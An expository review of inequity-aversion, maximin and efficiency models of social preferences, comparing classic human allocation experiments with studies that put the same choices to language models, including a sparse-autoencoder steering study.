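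The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that represents a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. To test whether these features cause the behaviour, they copied feature values recorded under one prompt into a run with the other. One set of 328 features was relatively more active on mathematics and logic problems than on questions about sentiment or stereotypes. Copying the selfish values of this set into the generous run lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, out of a gap of 27. Copying a similar number of features chosen at random from the rest of the selection lowered it by only 0.6 points.

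Zhang and colleagues then labelled each feature by the words it makes more likely in the output. About two thirds of the features they classed as strategic promote words such as "zero" and "minimal", which they count as self-interest, and one third promote words such as "split" and "equal", which they count as fairness. The fairness list also contains "half", "middle", "50", "40" and "60", and one of their example features promotes "middle" and "intermediate". A network that merely tended to name the midpoint would need such a feature too, so these labels can't distinguish fairness from a tendency to pick a focal number.

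The steering experiments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues combined the feature differences into a single vector, with generosity as the positive direction, and applied it in other games. Positive steering raised gifts, contributions to a common pot and offers in the ultimatum game. It also raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as a responder. A more altruistic responder should accept lower offers, because a rejection costs the other player money. Despite the paper's title, the vector therefore does not act like a larger weight on the partner's payoff. Inequity aversion or a norm of equal splits can explain both effects.

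A tendency towards larger numbers, or towards 50, would also explain these results. As a check, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and half of a stated sum isn't a tempting answer to any of them. Their dictator games with multiplied gifts come closer to testing this explanation. With a multiplier of 4, equal payoffs require a gift of $20, so a stronger dislike of inequality should lower any gift above $20. Positive steering raised gifts at this multiplier too, so if the unsteered gifts were already above $20, the vector made the payoffs more unequal.

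The trust game is similar because the amount the investor sends triples before the other player receives it. Llama sent 16.4% without steering and 43.2% with it. If the investor expects nothing back, payoffs are equal at 25%, so the steered amount is more than equality requires and is closer to half. But an investor who expects some of the money back could reasonably send more. Zhang and colleagues did not measure what the model expected or fit a utility function to any of these choices.

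## Charness–Rabin choices put to language models

When the total is fixed, a dislike of unequal payoffs and a concern for the worse-off person both lead to an even split. Charness and Rabin separated these motives by having people choose between allocations with different totals, and researchers have given language models such choices since GPT-3.

The original experiments took place in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999. The 467 participants, most of them students, made 1,697 decisions in 29 games and were each paid for one or two of their decisions, picked at random. A hundred units in the games were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and $1 in Berkeley. In seven of the games, one person chose between two allocations for themselves and a passive partner.

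### Four one-sided choices

The table shows four of these choices. The chooser's payoff comes first, which reverses the order in the original paper. The last three columns give the condition under which each utility function predicts the second option.

| First option | Second option | People choosing the second | Linear altruism | Fehr–Schmidt | Maximin–efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | 69% | partner weight above 0 | never, if α is above 0 | w_behind above 0 |
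| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley | partner weight above 1/15 | never | w_behind above 1/15 |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | 73% | partner weight above 1/5 | β above 1/5 | w_ahead above 1/5 |
| (600, 300) | (500, 700) | 33% | partner weight above 1/5 | never, if α is at least β | 3·w_ahead + 2·w_behind above 1 |

The conditions follow from the two partner weights. In the second row, for example, a chooser who picks (375, 750) is behind, so the option is worth 375 + 375·w_behind, which exceeds 400 when w_behind is above 1/15.

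The first choice lets the partner have another 350 units without reducing the chooser's payoff. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser refuses because the gift would leave it with less than the partner, but only 31% of people did. Those who refused may not all have disliked inequality. In a related experiment by Charness and Grosskopf, about 33% preferred (600, 600) to (600, 900), but about 11% also preferred (600, 400) to (600, 600) because they wanted to be ahead. Charness and Rabin infer that about a third of the people who equalise payoffs when behind are competitive rather than averse to inequality.

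In the second choice, the same kind of gift costs the chooser 25 units, or 25 cents in Berkeley. About half of the choosers paid. No Fehr–Schmidt chooser would pay, because it would lose money and end up with less than the recipient. A maximin–efficiency chooser could choose either option, because the gift raises the total payoff by 325 but lowers the smallest payoff from 400 to 375.

The last two rows test linear altruism. The chooser gives up 100 units and the partner gains 400 in both, so a chooser who puts a fixed weight on the partner's payoff should accept both offers or reject both. Yet 73% accepted when the result was (600, 600) and only 33% when it was (500, 700). The two groups were students in different cities, but the difference is too large to be chance. A fixed weight cannot capture this effect of the chooser's position. A maximin–efficiency chooser who cares about the worst-off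 person and not the total (δ = 1) accepts only the even allocation if λ is between 1/5 and 1/3, and accepts both if λ is above 1/3.

The 33% who chose (500, 700) also violated the original Fehr–Schmidt limits. Charness and Rabin count this choice as consistent with inequity aversion because it shrinks the gap from 300 to 200 and they let β exceed α. Even under this looser definition, inequity aversion is consistent with only 75% of the choices in the seven one-sided games, compared with 97% for preferences in which w_ahead is at least w_behind and neither is negative.

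A class of preferences can fit most data simply because it rules out few choices, so Charness and Rabin also tested each theory on only the cases where it allowed just one of the two options. In those cases, inequity aversion was right 46% of the time and their own class was right 87% of the time.

These human shares have since become a rough benchmark for language models. Only 22 to 48 people played each one-sided game, and they played for money, whereas a language model's choices are hypothetical. Charness and Rabin also asked some of the Barcelona students about hypothetical games, and some of the answers suggested more aversion to inequality than the paid choices did.

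### The human weights, and what reciprocity adds

Charness and Rabin used the logit choice rule to fit the two partner weights to 903 choices, including those in which another player had moved first. A single weight for both positions is estimated at 0.21. With two weights, the estimates are 0.42 when the chooser is ahead and −0.01, indistinguishable from zero, when the chooser is behind. The log-likelihood (closer to zero means a better fit) is −593.4 for pure selfishness, −574.5 with one weight and −527.7 with two. Fixing the weight at zero when the chooser is behind barely worsens the fit, to −527.9.

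The average person in this fit cares about a partner who has less and gives almost no weight to one who has more. This puts the average on the boundary between the Fehr–Schmidt and maximin–efficiency models, and Charness and Rabin accept that neither fits significantly better than the simpler formula. Individuals differed, however. About half the choosers gave up money to help a partner who would have been at least as well off as they were anyway, while others refused to give a partner more even when it cost them nothing.

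The 0.42 matches the average human β that Cook and colleagues took from a meta-analysis for comparison with their language models. The two sources disagree about people who are behind, for whom the meta-analysis implies a w_behind of about −0.49. Charness and Rabin attribute the strongly negative weights in earlier research to the games that inspired models of inequity aversion, in which people could lower a richer partner's payoff mainly after that partner had just treated them badly.

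Their *response games* separate the two motives. Player A can take a fixed outcome or let player B choose between two allocations. B's options stay the same from game to game, while the outcome A passed up changes.

In several of the games, B chooses between 400 units for each player and an outcome that gives B 375 and A 750. When A had no move, about half of the B players gave up the 25 units to help A. Only 7% in Barcelona and 18% in Berkeley did so when A had passed up 550 units for each player, apparently hoping for the 750. When A had passed up an outcome that gave A 725 to 800 units and B nothing, 38% or 39% did. Kindness from A therefore did not make B more generous. Across all games in which B could help at a cost, B did so 44% of the time when A had no real say, 36% after A had helped, and 11% after A had misbehaved. Charness and Rabin call the drop after misbehaviour *concern withdrawal*.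 In the fitted model, misbehaviour lowers both partner weights by about 0.11.

One of the pairs is directly relevant to the ultimatum game. When the partner had made no prior move, none of 36 people chose (0, 0) over (200, 800), although a Fehr–Schmidt chooser with α above 1/3 would have. After the partner had turned down an even split, 6 of 58 people chose (0, 0). This is still few, but Charness and Rabin treat the comparison as limited evidence because other studies find more rejections of such divisions. Still, giving language models the same pair of games could show whether those that reject low ultimatum offers do so because of the payoffs or because of the proposer's behaviour.

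### Homo silicus, with and without instructions

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) was an early attempt to put these choices to a language model. Horton proposed that economists use language models as they use *homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested agent of their theories, by giving the agent money, information and preferences and seeing what it does. He called the language-model version *homo silicus* and tried out the idea on versions of GPT-3, with choices derived from Charness and Rabin and from two other classic studies.

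Horton, Filippas and Manning revised the paper under the same title in February 2026. They moved the GPT-3 results to an appendix, calling those models woefully out of date, and ran the experiments on newer ones. In the one-sided choices, an agent told that it cares only about equity picks the equal allocations, one told that it cares about efficiency picks the larger total payoffs, and one told that it is self-interested picks its own highest payoff. Without such an instruction, some models choose efficiently, while others tend to choose selfishly.

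Following the instructions takes some work, because the three goals lead to different patterns of choices. An agent that cares only about equality should choose the option with the smaller gap between payoffs, so it should take (400, 400) over (375, 750), (500, 700) over (600, 300), and even (0, 0) over (200, 800). An efficient agent takes (375, 750), (500, 700) and (200, 800), and a selfish one takes (400, 400), (600, 300) and (200, 800).

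Prompts that tell a model which goal to pursue work best as a comprehension test. If a model cannot find the larger total when told to look for it, there is little point in fitting a preference for efficiency to its unprompted choices. Passing the test does not show which goal the model pursues when it isn't given one. The main result on that question is that models differ, so a utility function fitted to one model's default choices can't represent language models in general.

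### From choices to motives

Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, used choices of the same form with different payoffs. Each of the four payoffs in a choice could be 0, 200, 400 or 600, which gives 240 choices after removing those with two identical options. They tested two GPT models, four of Meta's LLaMA models and two from Mistral, none of which is still current.

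The grid improves on the original games because most of its pairs differ from the published ones and every pair of options appears in both orders. Using both orders distinguishes a model that always picks the first option from a model with a preference.

Leng and Yuan then regressed the choices on four motives: a higher payoff for the chooser, a bigger lead over the partner, a smaller gap between the two payoffs and a larger total. Each motive is a variable that equals +1 if it favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it is neutral. They call the last motive "social welfare", but this literature usually calls it efficiency, because it gives no extra weight to the worst-off person.

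They conclude that most of the models do not act from self-interest alone and often make choices that reflect social welfare. The more capable GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested, while the more capable LLaMA models were more self-interested.

The regression variables record only the direction of each motive, so their coefficients are not partner weights. For example, one choice might be between (600, 0) and (400, 400), and another between (600, 0) and (400, 600). To help the partner, the chooser gives up 200 in both, but the partner gains 400 in the first and 600 in the second. All four variables take the same values in the two choices, so the regression cannot use the difference in how much the partner gains per unit given up, which is needed to estimate a weight.

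The coefficients still give some information about the utility functions. A linear altruist with equal weights always takes the larger total, so only the total should affect its choices. A smaller gap should also matter to a maximin–efficiency chooser, because caring about the lower of two payoffs partly means wanting a smaller gap. A positive coefficient on the smaller gap therefore doesn't prove inequity aversion.

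The regression also does not distinguish gaps in the chooser's favour from gaps in the partner's. Charness and Rabin's participants on average cared about the first kind and ignored the second, and this regression would combine the two responses into one moderate estimate. Fitting w_ahead and w_behind to the same 240 choices with a logit rule would estimate them separately.

To test reciprocity, Leng and Yuan let player A move first and compare how often the language model picks the option better for A after a helpful move and after a harmful one. They also test whether the model treats A differently depending on whether A helped or harmed a third player. Most models show both kinds of reciprocity.

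The comparison leaves out a case in which A had no move, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding kindness from that of withdrawing concern. In Charness and Rabin's human data, the same comparison gives a difference of 25 points, none of which comes from rewarding kindness.

Leng and Yuan also analyse the reasoning that the models write before they choose. They listed values from the literature on social preferences, with a definition and an example of each. A separate language model then labelled every sentence of the reasoning either as a restatement of the task or as an expression of a value, such as fairness or self-interest. A research assistant checked a random sample of 100. Finally, Leng and Yuan used a standard machine-learning program to predict each choice from the labels and the payoffs.

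The prediction is reliable. Mentions of altruism, fairness or cooperation make the choice that helps the partner more likely, and mentions of self-interest or competition make it less likely. Since the program also receives the payoffs as input, its overall accuracy does not show how much the labels contribute. A model that writes a paragraph in favour of fairness before naming an option will also usually name the one the paragraph supports, whatever led it to write that paragraph.

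The labels could be more informative where the utility functions agree. Both Fehr–Schmidt and maximin–efficiency can recommend (600, 600) over (700, 200), Fehr–Schmidt because that allocation closes a gap and maximin–efficiency because it also raises the total. If models that mentioned equality in that choice then refused (375, 750), while those that mentioned the total accepted it, the stated reasons would help identify the utility function.

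### Fitting agents to a human sample

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, use the Charness–Rabin choices for a different purpose, to build agents that predict what people will do. They search for prompts that make the answers of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, resemble those of a human sample.

Manning and Horton first collected 1,000 answers to each of six one-sided choices without special instructions. GPT-4o strongly favoured the option labelled "Right" in nearly every one, while people were divided on all but the choice between (200, 800) and (0, 0). In Charness and Rabin's list, the right-hand option gives the partner more in every one-sided game except that one. Manning and Horton seem to have swapped its options, since they report that everyone chose "Right" there. If so, a preference for the partner's payoff and a habit of picking the second option would produce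 the same answers. Fehr–Schmidt preferences cannot explain an answer of (375, 750) if GPT-4o was choosing by payoffs, but establishing that it was would require shuffling the order of the options.

To imitate the human sample, they wrote a prompt that rates an agent from 1 to 10 on efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. They combined three such agents and searched for the ratings that brought the mixture closest to the human shares. The search tried twenty sets and settled on these:

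| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The ratings resemble parameters of a utility function, but they are words in a prompt, and their effect depends on how GPT-4o interprets them. No formula specifies how much of its own money an agent should give up when its self-interest and inequity aversion are both 10. The thousand possible profiles also allow more than 160 million combinations of three agents, so many other sets may fit as well as the best of the twenty.

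Manning and Horton measured fit as the average absolute difference between the human and simulated shares choosing an option. An error of 0.20 means the simulation is off by 20 percentage points on average. They tested the three agents on the 20 response games, which were not used in the search, and on eight new three-player games.

The table adds two benchmarks calculated from Charness and Rabin's published results. One is an agent that picks each option half the time. The other is the logit model with their estimated weights of 0.42 and −0.01. The logit model has no entry for first movers, whose choices depend on what they expect the second mover to do.

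| Games | GPT-4o without instructions | Fitted agents | Random choice | Two-weight logit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided choices | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Response games, first mover | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 | – |
| Response games, second mover | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| New three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 | – | – |

The agents are a large improvement on GPT-4o without instructions, but in the one-sided choices they are only slightly better than tossing a coin. GPT-4o's nearly unanimous answers are so far from the divided human ones that almost any change that made them more varied would have halved the error. The two-weight model does clearly better with three numbers, although it predicts that 58% of people will choose (500, 700), which is 25 points off.

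Second movers' choices in the response games are better evidence for the agents. The agents' error on these choices is 0.15, well below a coin flip's and about the same as the two-weight model's. Charness and Rabin fitted the two-weight model to these same choices, whereas Manning and Horton fitted the agents only to the one-sided choices.

As a control, Manning and Horton repeated the search with traits unrelated to money: fondness for the television series *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and skill at swimming. No combination of these did better than plain GPT-4o, even on the choices used for the search. This shows that not just any set of ratings in a prompt improves the fit, and that GPT-4o connects words such as "efficiency" with the right options. A tougher control would be a mixture of agents who always take the money and agents who always give it away, which would also break up the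 unanimity.

The fitted ratings describe GPT-4o's best imitation of students in the late 1990s, not its own preferences. The same search could have produced agents that match a sample of misers. GPT-4o's default answers measure its own preferences, as far as anything does, and the fitted agents are designed to depart from those answers.

The share of choices an allocation receives means different things for people and for language models. When half of the people in a game choose (375, 750), some of them probably always would and others never would, whereas a language model that chooses it in half of its answers to the same prompt is being inconsistent. A noise parameter does not distinguish these cases, and Charness and Rabin acknowledge that it is a crude substitute for differences between people.

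### Whether the models had seen the answers

In 2002, Charness and Rabin published their games along with the share of people who chose each option. Horton and colleagues assume that language models have trained on most, if not all, published social science, and warn that a simulation can look robust because the model repeats memorised results.

GPT-4o's unprompted answers were further from the human percentages than a coin toss, so it was not simply reciting them. But a model can benefit from a paper in its training data without reproducing the paper's table. The prompts for the fitted agents use the vocabulary in which economists discuss these games, and GPT-4o may have learned from those discussions which option in a Charness–Rabin pair counts as efficient or inequity-averse. Leaving the response games out of the search does not rule this out, since they appeared in the same paper as the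 one-sided choices.

Manning and Horton say a formal guarantee would need test data that had never gone into building the model, and they consider this impossible to obtain in practice for existing experiments. They therefore wrote the eight three-player games themselves, with payoffs that, to their knowledge, no public experiment had used. They preregistered the games and the agents' ratings, then recruited 494 people online. Each person made three choices and could earn a bonus of up to $1.

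The fitted agents' error was 0.206 on these games, against 0.259 for plain GPT-4o and 0.264 for the agents with irrelevant traits. The reduction was about a fifth, compared with a half to two thirds in the published response games. The gain may be smaller because familiarity with the published games had helped there, or because the new games involved three players and a different group of people. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

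Predicting an even split in every game would probably have been at least as accurate as using the agents. In one of the eight games, every participant chose the same option, so the error of an even-split prediction there is 0.5. For its average error to reach the agents' 0.206, it would have to be off by more than 0.16 on average in the other seven games, where Manning and Horton describe people as fairly evenly divided.

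Contamination can also limit what an experiment shows about a model's default preference. A default learned from reading about fairness experiments is still the model's default, but it may apply only to choices that resemble the published ones. Horton and colleagues show how to check for this in another of their experiments, in which people judge whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten new versions with other goods.

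For allocation choices, the equivalent is to change the payoffs, the story and the order of the options. One of the new three-player games shows why the order deserves attention. Option A gives the chooser $1.00 and the other two players $0.75 each, while Option B gives the chooser $0.50 and the others $1.00 each. Both total $2.50, but Option A pays the chooser more, has smaller gaps between players and leaves the worst-off player with more. Only someone who values the others' money above their own would have a reason to prefer Option B. Yet plain GPT-4o leaned towards Option B in nearly all of the eight games, just as it had leaned towards "Right" in the one-sided choices.

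## Three-person allocations: equality against total payoff and the worst-off

In a two-person game, when the chooser is ahead, the other person is the worst-off, so disliking being ahead and caring about the worst-off result in the same gift. With a third person, the two motives can conflict. If the chooser's payoff is between the other two, the experimenter can change those two while keeping the chooser's the same.

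The utility functions differ in what they take from such an allocation. An ERC chooser looks only at its own payoff and its share of the total, and likes a share of one third best. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser compares itself with each of the others:

U = x − (α/2)·(sum of the others' leads over the chooser) − (β/2)·(sum of the chooser's leads over the others)

Maximin depends on the lowest of the three payoffs, and efficiency on their sum. Suppose the options are (10, 10, 10) and (10, 18, 2), with the chooser's payoff first. An ERC chooser is indifferent because it gets 10 out of 30 in both, and someone who cares only about the total is indifferent because both sum to 30. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser loses 4α + 4β in the uneven allocation, and a maximin chooser prefers the equal one because its lowest payoff is 10 rather than 2.

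In Charness and Rabin's experiment, 54% of choosers preferred (575, 575, 575) to (600, 900, 300), where the first number is the chooser's own payoff. Engelmann and Strobel cite this result in their survey as clear evidence against ERC. The chooser gets exactly a third of the total in both allocations, so an ERC chooser should take the extra 25. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser gives it up if α + β is above 1/6. Someone with enough concern for the worst-off also gives it up, so the choice does not separate those two models.

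### Taxing the rich to help the poor

To separate concerns for equality, total payoff and the worst-off, Engelmann and Strobel gave 586 students in introductory economics courses in Berlin a sheet with three allocations (*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, 2004). Each student picked one as if they were the chooser, and a later draw decided who had that role. The payoffs were in Deutsche Marks, each worth about 50 US cents.

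In the taxation games, the chooser has a fixed middle income. The table shows the version called Ex, which 30 students played.

| Option | Chooser | Richer person | Poorer person | Total | Predicted by | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 21 | 3 | 36 | ERC, efficiency | 40% |
| B | 12 | 17 | 4 | 33 | none | 17% |
| C | 12 | 13 | 5 | 30 | Fehr–Schmidt, maximin | 43% |

Moving from A to C costs the richer person 8 marks and gives the poorer one 2. This narrows the gap between the chooser and each of the others, so a Fehr–Schmidt chooser picks C. An ERC chooser picks A, because the chooser's 12 marks are then exactly a third of the total. A maximin–efficiency chooser picks A if δ, the weight on the worst-off relative to the total, is below 3/4, and C if it is above. Different values of δ can therefore account for everyone except the students who chose B, the compromise.

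In the companion game Fx, helping the poorer person raises the total. The options are (10, 17, 9), (10, 18, 5) and (10, 19, 1), with totals of 36, 33 and 30. The first option is the best under Fehr–Schmidt, maximin and efficiency, and 87% of the students chose it. If students had cared only about the differences between their own payoff and the others', C in the first game should have been about as popular, but its share was half as large.

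Two earlier versions, with 68 students each, gave nearly the same results. Across both, 60% of choices matched the Fehr–Schmidt prediction, 23% matched the ERC prediction, and 62% maximized the total payoff.

Ey tests ERC further by cutting the chooser's payoff in Ex from 12 marks to 9 and keeping the other payoffs the same. An ERC chooser should switch from A to C, because 9 marks are a third of the 27-mark total there, while the other predictions don't change. The choices hardly differed from those in Ex, with 40% for A and 37% for C.

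### Taking from the poor to hold back the rich

In the taxation games, Fehr–Schmidt and maximin always predict the same choice. In the envy games, their predictions conflict because the richer and the poorer person gain or lose together.

| Option | Chooser | Richer person | Poorer person | Total | Predicted by | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 | 5 | 29 | efficiency, maximin | 70% |
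| B | 8 | 13 | 3 | 24 | ERC | 27% |
| C | 8 | 10 | 1 | 19 | Fehr–Schmidt | 3% |

Someone with Fehr–Schmidt preferences values A at 8 − 4α − 1.5β and C at 8 − α − 3.5β, and prefers C when α is more than two thirds of β. In the original model, α is at least as large as β, so anyone who minds inequality at all prefers C. Choosing C over A takes 4 marks from the poorest person in order to take 6 from the richest, and one student in thirty chose it.

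Engelmann and Strobel note that a Fehr–Schmidt chooser would also pick A if β could exceed α by enough, so the result counts against the model's original limits on α and β but not against every kind of inequality aversion. They are also cautious about the 27% who chose B, because B ranks second on both the total and the lowest payoff, and maximin–efficiency choosers who sometimes make mistakes would produce much the same pattern.

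In one variant, the chooser's own payoff also depended on the choice, at 7 marks under A, 8 under B and 9 under C. Selfishness and Fehr–Schmidt both predict C. Even so, 23 of 30 students chose A, giving up 2 of 9 marks so that the other two people gained 10 between them. When A cost only 1 mark, 18 of 30 chose it. Oddly, fewer people made the cheaper sacrifice, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

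### When the chooser is richest or poorest

Fehr–Schmidt ignores inequality between other people. In one game, a rich chooser gets 12 marks whichever option they pick, and the options are (12, 11, 2), (12, 8, 3) and (12, 5, 4). The last option splits the money most equally between the other two, but it leaves the chooser a combined 15 marks ahead of them, against 11 in the first. Fehr–Schmidt and ERC therefore both predict the first option, which 27% chose. Maximin predicts the last, which 53% chose.

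When the chooser is the poorest and the options are (4, 14, 5), (4, 11, 6) and (4, 8, 7), the lowest payoff is always the chooser's own 4 marks, so maximin does not favor any option. 60% of the students chose the first option, which has the largest total. A third chose the last, the option that Fehr–Schmidt and ERC predict.

The maximin–efficiency model cannot explain that third, because any positive weight on the total favours the first option. Some of these students may have been competitive. Others may have cared more about people the poorer they were, without giving special weight to the very poorest. The last option gives the richest person 6 marks less and the middle person 2 marks more, so it is better for a chooser who weights the middle person's money at least three times as heavily as the richest person's. That chooser gives positive weight to everyone's payoff and has no aversion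 to being behind.

### What the regression can and cannot show

Engelmann and Strobel then pooled the games and fitted a logit model. Each extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied the odds that a student chose an allocation by 1.49, and each extra mark in the total multiplied them by 1.23. Both effects were statistically significant, but neither of the two Fehr–Schmidt terms was, and the ERC term had a small coefficient with the opposite sign to the one ERC predicts. In a second version of the regression, the student's own payoff wasn't significant either, but it had varied in only three of the eleven games.

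When they left out the lowest payoff, a combined measure of the chooser's payoff gaps became highly significant. They conclude that Fehr–Schmidt fits the taxation games better than ERC because its predictions there coincide with those of maximin.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, object that the regression cannot support such a strong conclusion. Its four variables are the total payoff, the chooser's own payoff, and two terms for being behind and ahead of the others, and they are not independent. For any three payoffs, the others' leads over the chooser minus the chooser's leads over the others equal the total minus three times the chooser's payoff. Under option A of the envy game, for example, 8 − 3 = 29 − (3 × 8). The regression must therefore omit one variable, and the choice of which one is arbitrary. Fehr and colleagues report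 a re-estimation by Mathias Erlei in which the total is no longer significant once the term for being ahead is left out. If the total is left out instead, own payoff and the term for being behind become highly significant.

They are right about the significance tests, and no choice of payoffs would have avoided the problem, because the relation is an identity. Adding a taste for efficiency to Fehr–Schmidt causes the same problem in two-person games. But dropping a redundant variable changes the coefficients and not the fit, so the estimated effect of giving a particular person another mark stays the same. These effects can be calculated from the published odds ratios, ignoring the small ERC term.

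| One more mark for | Change in the log-odds of choosing the allocation |
|---|---|
| the worst-off person | +0.51 |
| the chooser, with one person richer and one poorer | +0.42 |
| someone poorer than the chooser but not worst off | +0.11 |
| someone richer than the chooser | +0.10 |

The last number is positive, but inequity aversion requires it to be negative. The term for being behind, which becomes significant in Erlei's version, must therefore have the opposite sign to the one Fehr and Schmidt assume, meaning that on average these students liked a richer person to gain.

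Fehr and colleagues also object that the average may hide differences between people. A third of the students chose the most equal option when they were poorest, and even a minority of inequality-averse people can change the outcome of a strategic game.

### Economics students and everyone else

The dispute came to be mainly about the participants. Engelmann and Strobel had ended their paper by suggesting that people who depart from selfishness may be "just better economists". Their participants were studying economics or business, and Fehr and colleagues suspected that such students either choose the subject because they value efficiency or learn to value it by studying it. Fehr and colleagues repeated two of the games, Ey and the one with a poor chooser, with several groups of participants.

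| Group | Ey: largest total | Ey: most equal | Poor chooser: largest total | Poor chooser: most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, economics (original) | 40% | 37% | 60% | 33% |
| Munich, economics | 66% | 23% | 58% | 28% |
| Munich, other subjects | 27% | 58% | 25% | 54% |
| Zurich, economics | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Zurich, law and medical students and bank employees | 38% | 48% | 33% | 52% |

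Across all the data, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the most equal allocation, controlling for sex. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Among the Zurich participants, political attitudes made no difference.

This is strong evidence that the original experiment overstated the taste for efficiency, but weaker evidence for inequity aversion. In Ey, the most equal option is also the maximin option. In the game with a poor chooser, the most equal option would also appeal to someone who is competitive or who gives more weight to poorer people. The envy game would have been a better test, because there the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that the chooser will make both other people worse off, but Fehr and colleagues did not repeat it.

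The *American Economic Review* published two comments, by Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) and by Bolton and Ockenfels, with a reply by Engelmann and Strobel (2006). Bolton and Ockenfels had groups of three vote between an equal allocation and an unequal one with a larger total. Equality won more often, and they concluded that people will pay more for equality than for efficiency. In their survey a year later, Engelmann and Strobel answer that the equal allocation added much more equality than the unequal one added money. The vote also always included a perfectly equal option, which may have special appeal and which their own games had left out.

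That difference matters for language models because many of them split a sum evenly whenever they can. The Berlin games have no equal split, so a model cannot choose one out of habit.

Engelmann and Strobel point out that Charness and Rabin's participants at Berkeley were not economics students, yet their choices still strongly supported the maximin–efficiency model. They accept that participants' background matters, but not that efficiency is unimportant to people who don't study economics.

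Another finding did not replicate. When economics students played an ultimatum game first, the share choosing the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in Ey and by 15 in the game with a poor chooser. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the ultimatum game made the students see each other as opponents. According to the survey, von der Twer tried to replicate this with an ultimatum game, an auction and a prisoner's dilemma, but each time the share rose slightly and the change was insignificant.

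The survey also describes an experiment by Kamas and Preston in which each person made ten three-person choices. The choices consistently fitted inequality aversion for about 27% of people, maximin–efficiency for 25% and selfishness for 14%. But for about three quarters of the inequality-averse group, the choices fitted only if α was above β in some games and below it in others, so no single Fehr–Schmidt function described them.

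How closely a language model matches "humans" in these games therefore depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. A model that always picked the largest total would agree with most of the economics students in Munich and disagree with most other students at the same university.

### Language models dividing goods among others

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had to determine the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes along with money, among people who valued the goods differently. The ten problems and the human answers came from an experiment by Herreiner and Puppe. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

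An example from the paper shows how the criteria differ. Person 1 values three goods, here called P, Q and R, at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. A good may also go to nobody.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values | Criterion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | (45, 40) | envy-free |
| R | P | (35, 35) | equitable |
| P | Q and R | (45, 65) | maximin |
| P and R | Q | (80, 40) | largest total |

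An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. It is *equitable* if it minimizes the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. If only money were being divided, both would mean an even split. Here the equitable allocation discards Q and leaves person 1 envious, since person 1 would rather have P.

People often chose the equitable allocation in such problems. The language models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. When no allocation was both, they often chose an envy-free one and hardly ever an equitable one. Claude's answers were envy-free 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people, and the other three models had lower rates than people. Maximin was a secondary influence on the models' answers, mainly when several allocations were envy-free. In two problems with more goods, the answers of Claude, Llama and Gemini often met no recognisable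 criterion.

Money should make equality easier to reach. If the example also included 15 units of money, an experimenter could start from (45, 40), give 5 to person 1 and 10 to person 2, and bring both to 50, leaving no envy. People often used money this way. Of the four models, only GPT-4o did, while the others favoured a large total over fairness with or without money.

When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of finished allocations, GPT-4o and Claude consistently picked the equitable one. With three people and six goods, each of which may also go to nobody, there are 4,096 possible allocations, so a model's failure to find the equitable one doesn't show that it lacks a preference for equality. Claude mostly seems to have followed a shortcut, giving each person the single good they valued most and discarding the rest. The menu is therefore the better measure of preference, and it is also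 closer to the Berlin games, where students saw three finished allocations.

Without an explicit request for fairness, the models maximised total value, so the main results show what the models present as fair rather than what they choose by default.

### Choosing as an outsider

In these problems the model usually divides things among other people and receives nothing, so the parameters of most of the utility functions can't be estimated. The weight b in linear altruism multiplies the chooser's own payoff, which doesn't exist here, and α and β in the Fehr–Schmidt function apply to gaps between the chooser and others. Setting the missing payoff to zero doesn't help, because a Fehr–Schmidt chooser would then be behind everybody and would want the others to have as little as possible. An ERC chooser would have a share of zero in every allocation that gave the others anything, and would be indifferent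 among those allocations.

In the maximin–efficiency model, λ, the weight on the social good against self-interest, drops out, but δ remains and sets the trade-off between the worst-off person's payoff and the total. In the example with three goods, an outsider with δ above 2/3 picks (45, 65) and one with δ below 2/3 picks (80, 40). No δ between 0 and 1 leads to (35, 35) or (45, 40), because both have a smaller total and a lower minimum than (45, 65). The model therefore can't explain people who choose equality despite these losses, or language models that discard goods to avoid envy.

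There is some evidence that people's choices as outsiders predict their choices when they have a share in the money. In an experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, described by Engelmann and Strobel, people who favoured equality over a larger total when their own money was involved tended to do the same when dividing money among others. The evidence on language models suggests otherwise. Hosseini and Khanna found that all four models' answers shifted when the prompt made the model one of the participants, while the human answers showed no significant change.

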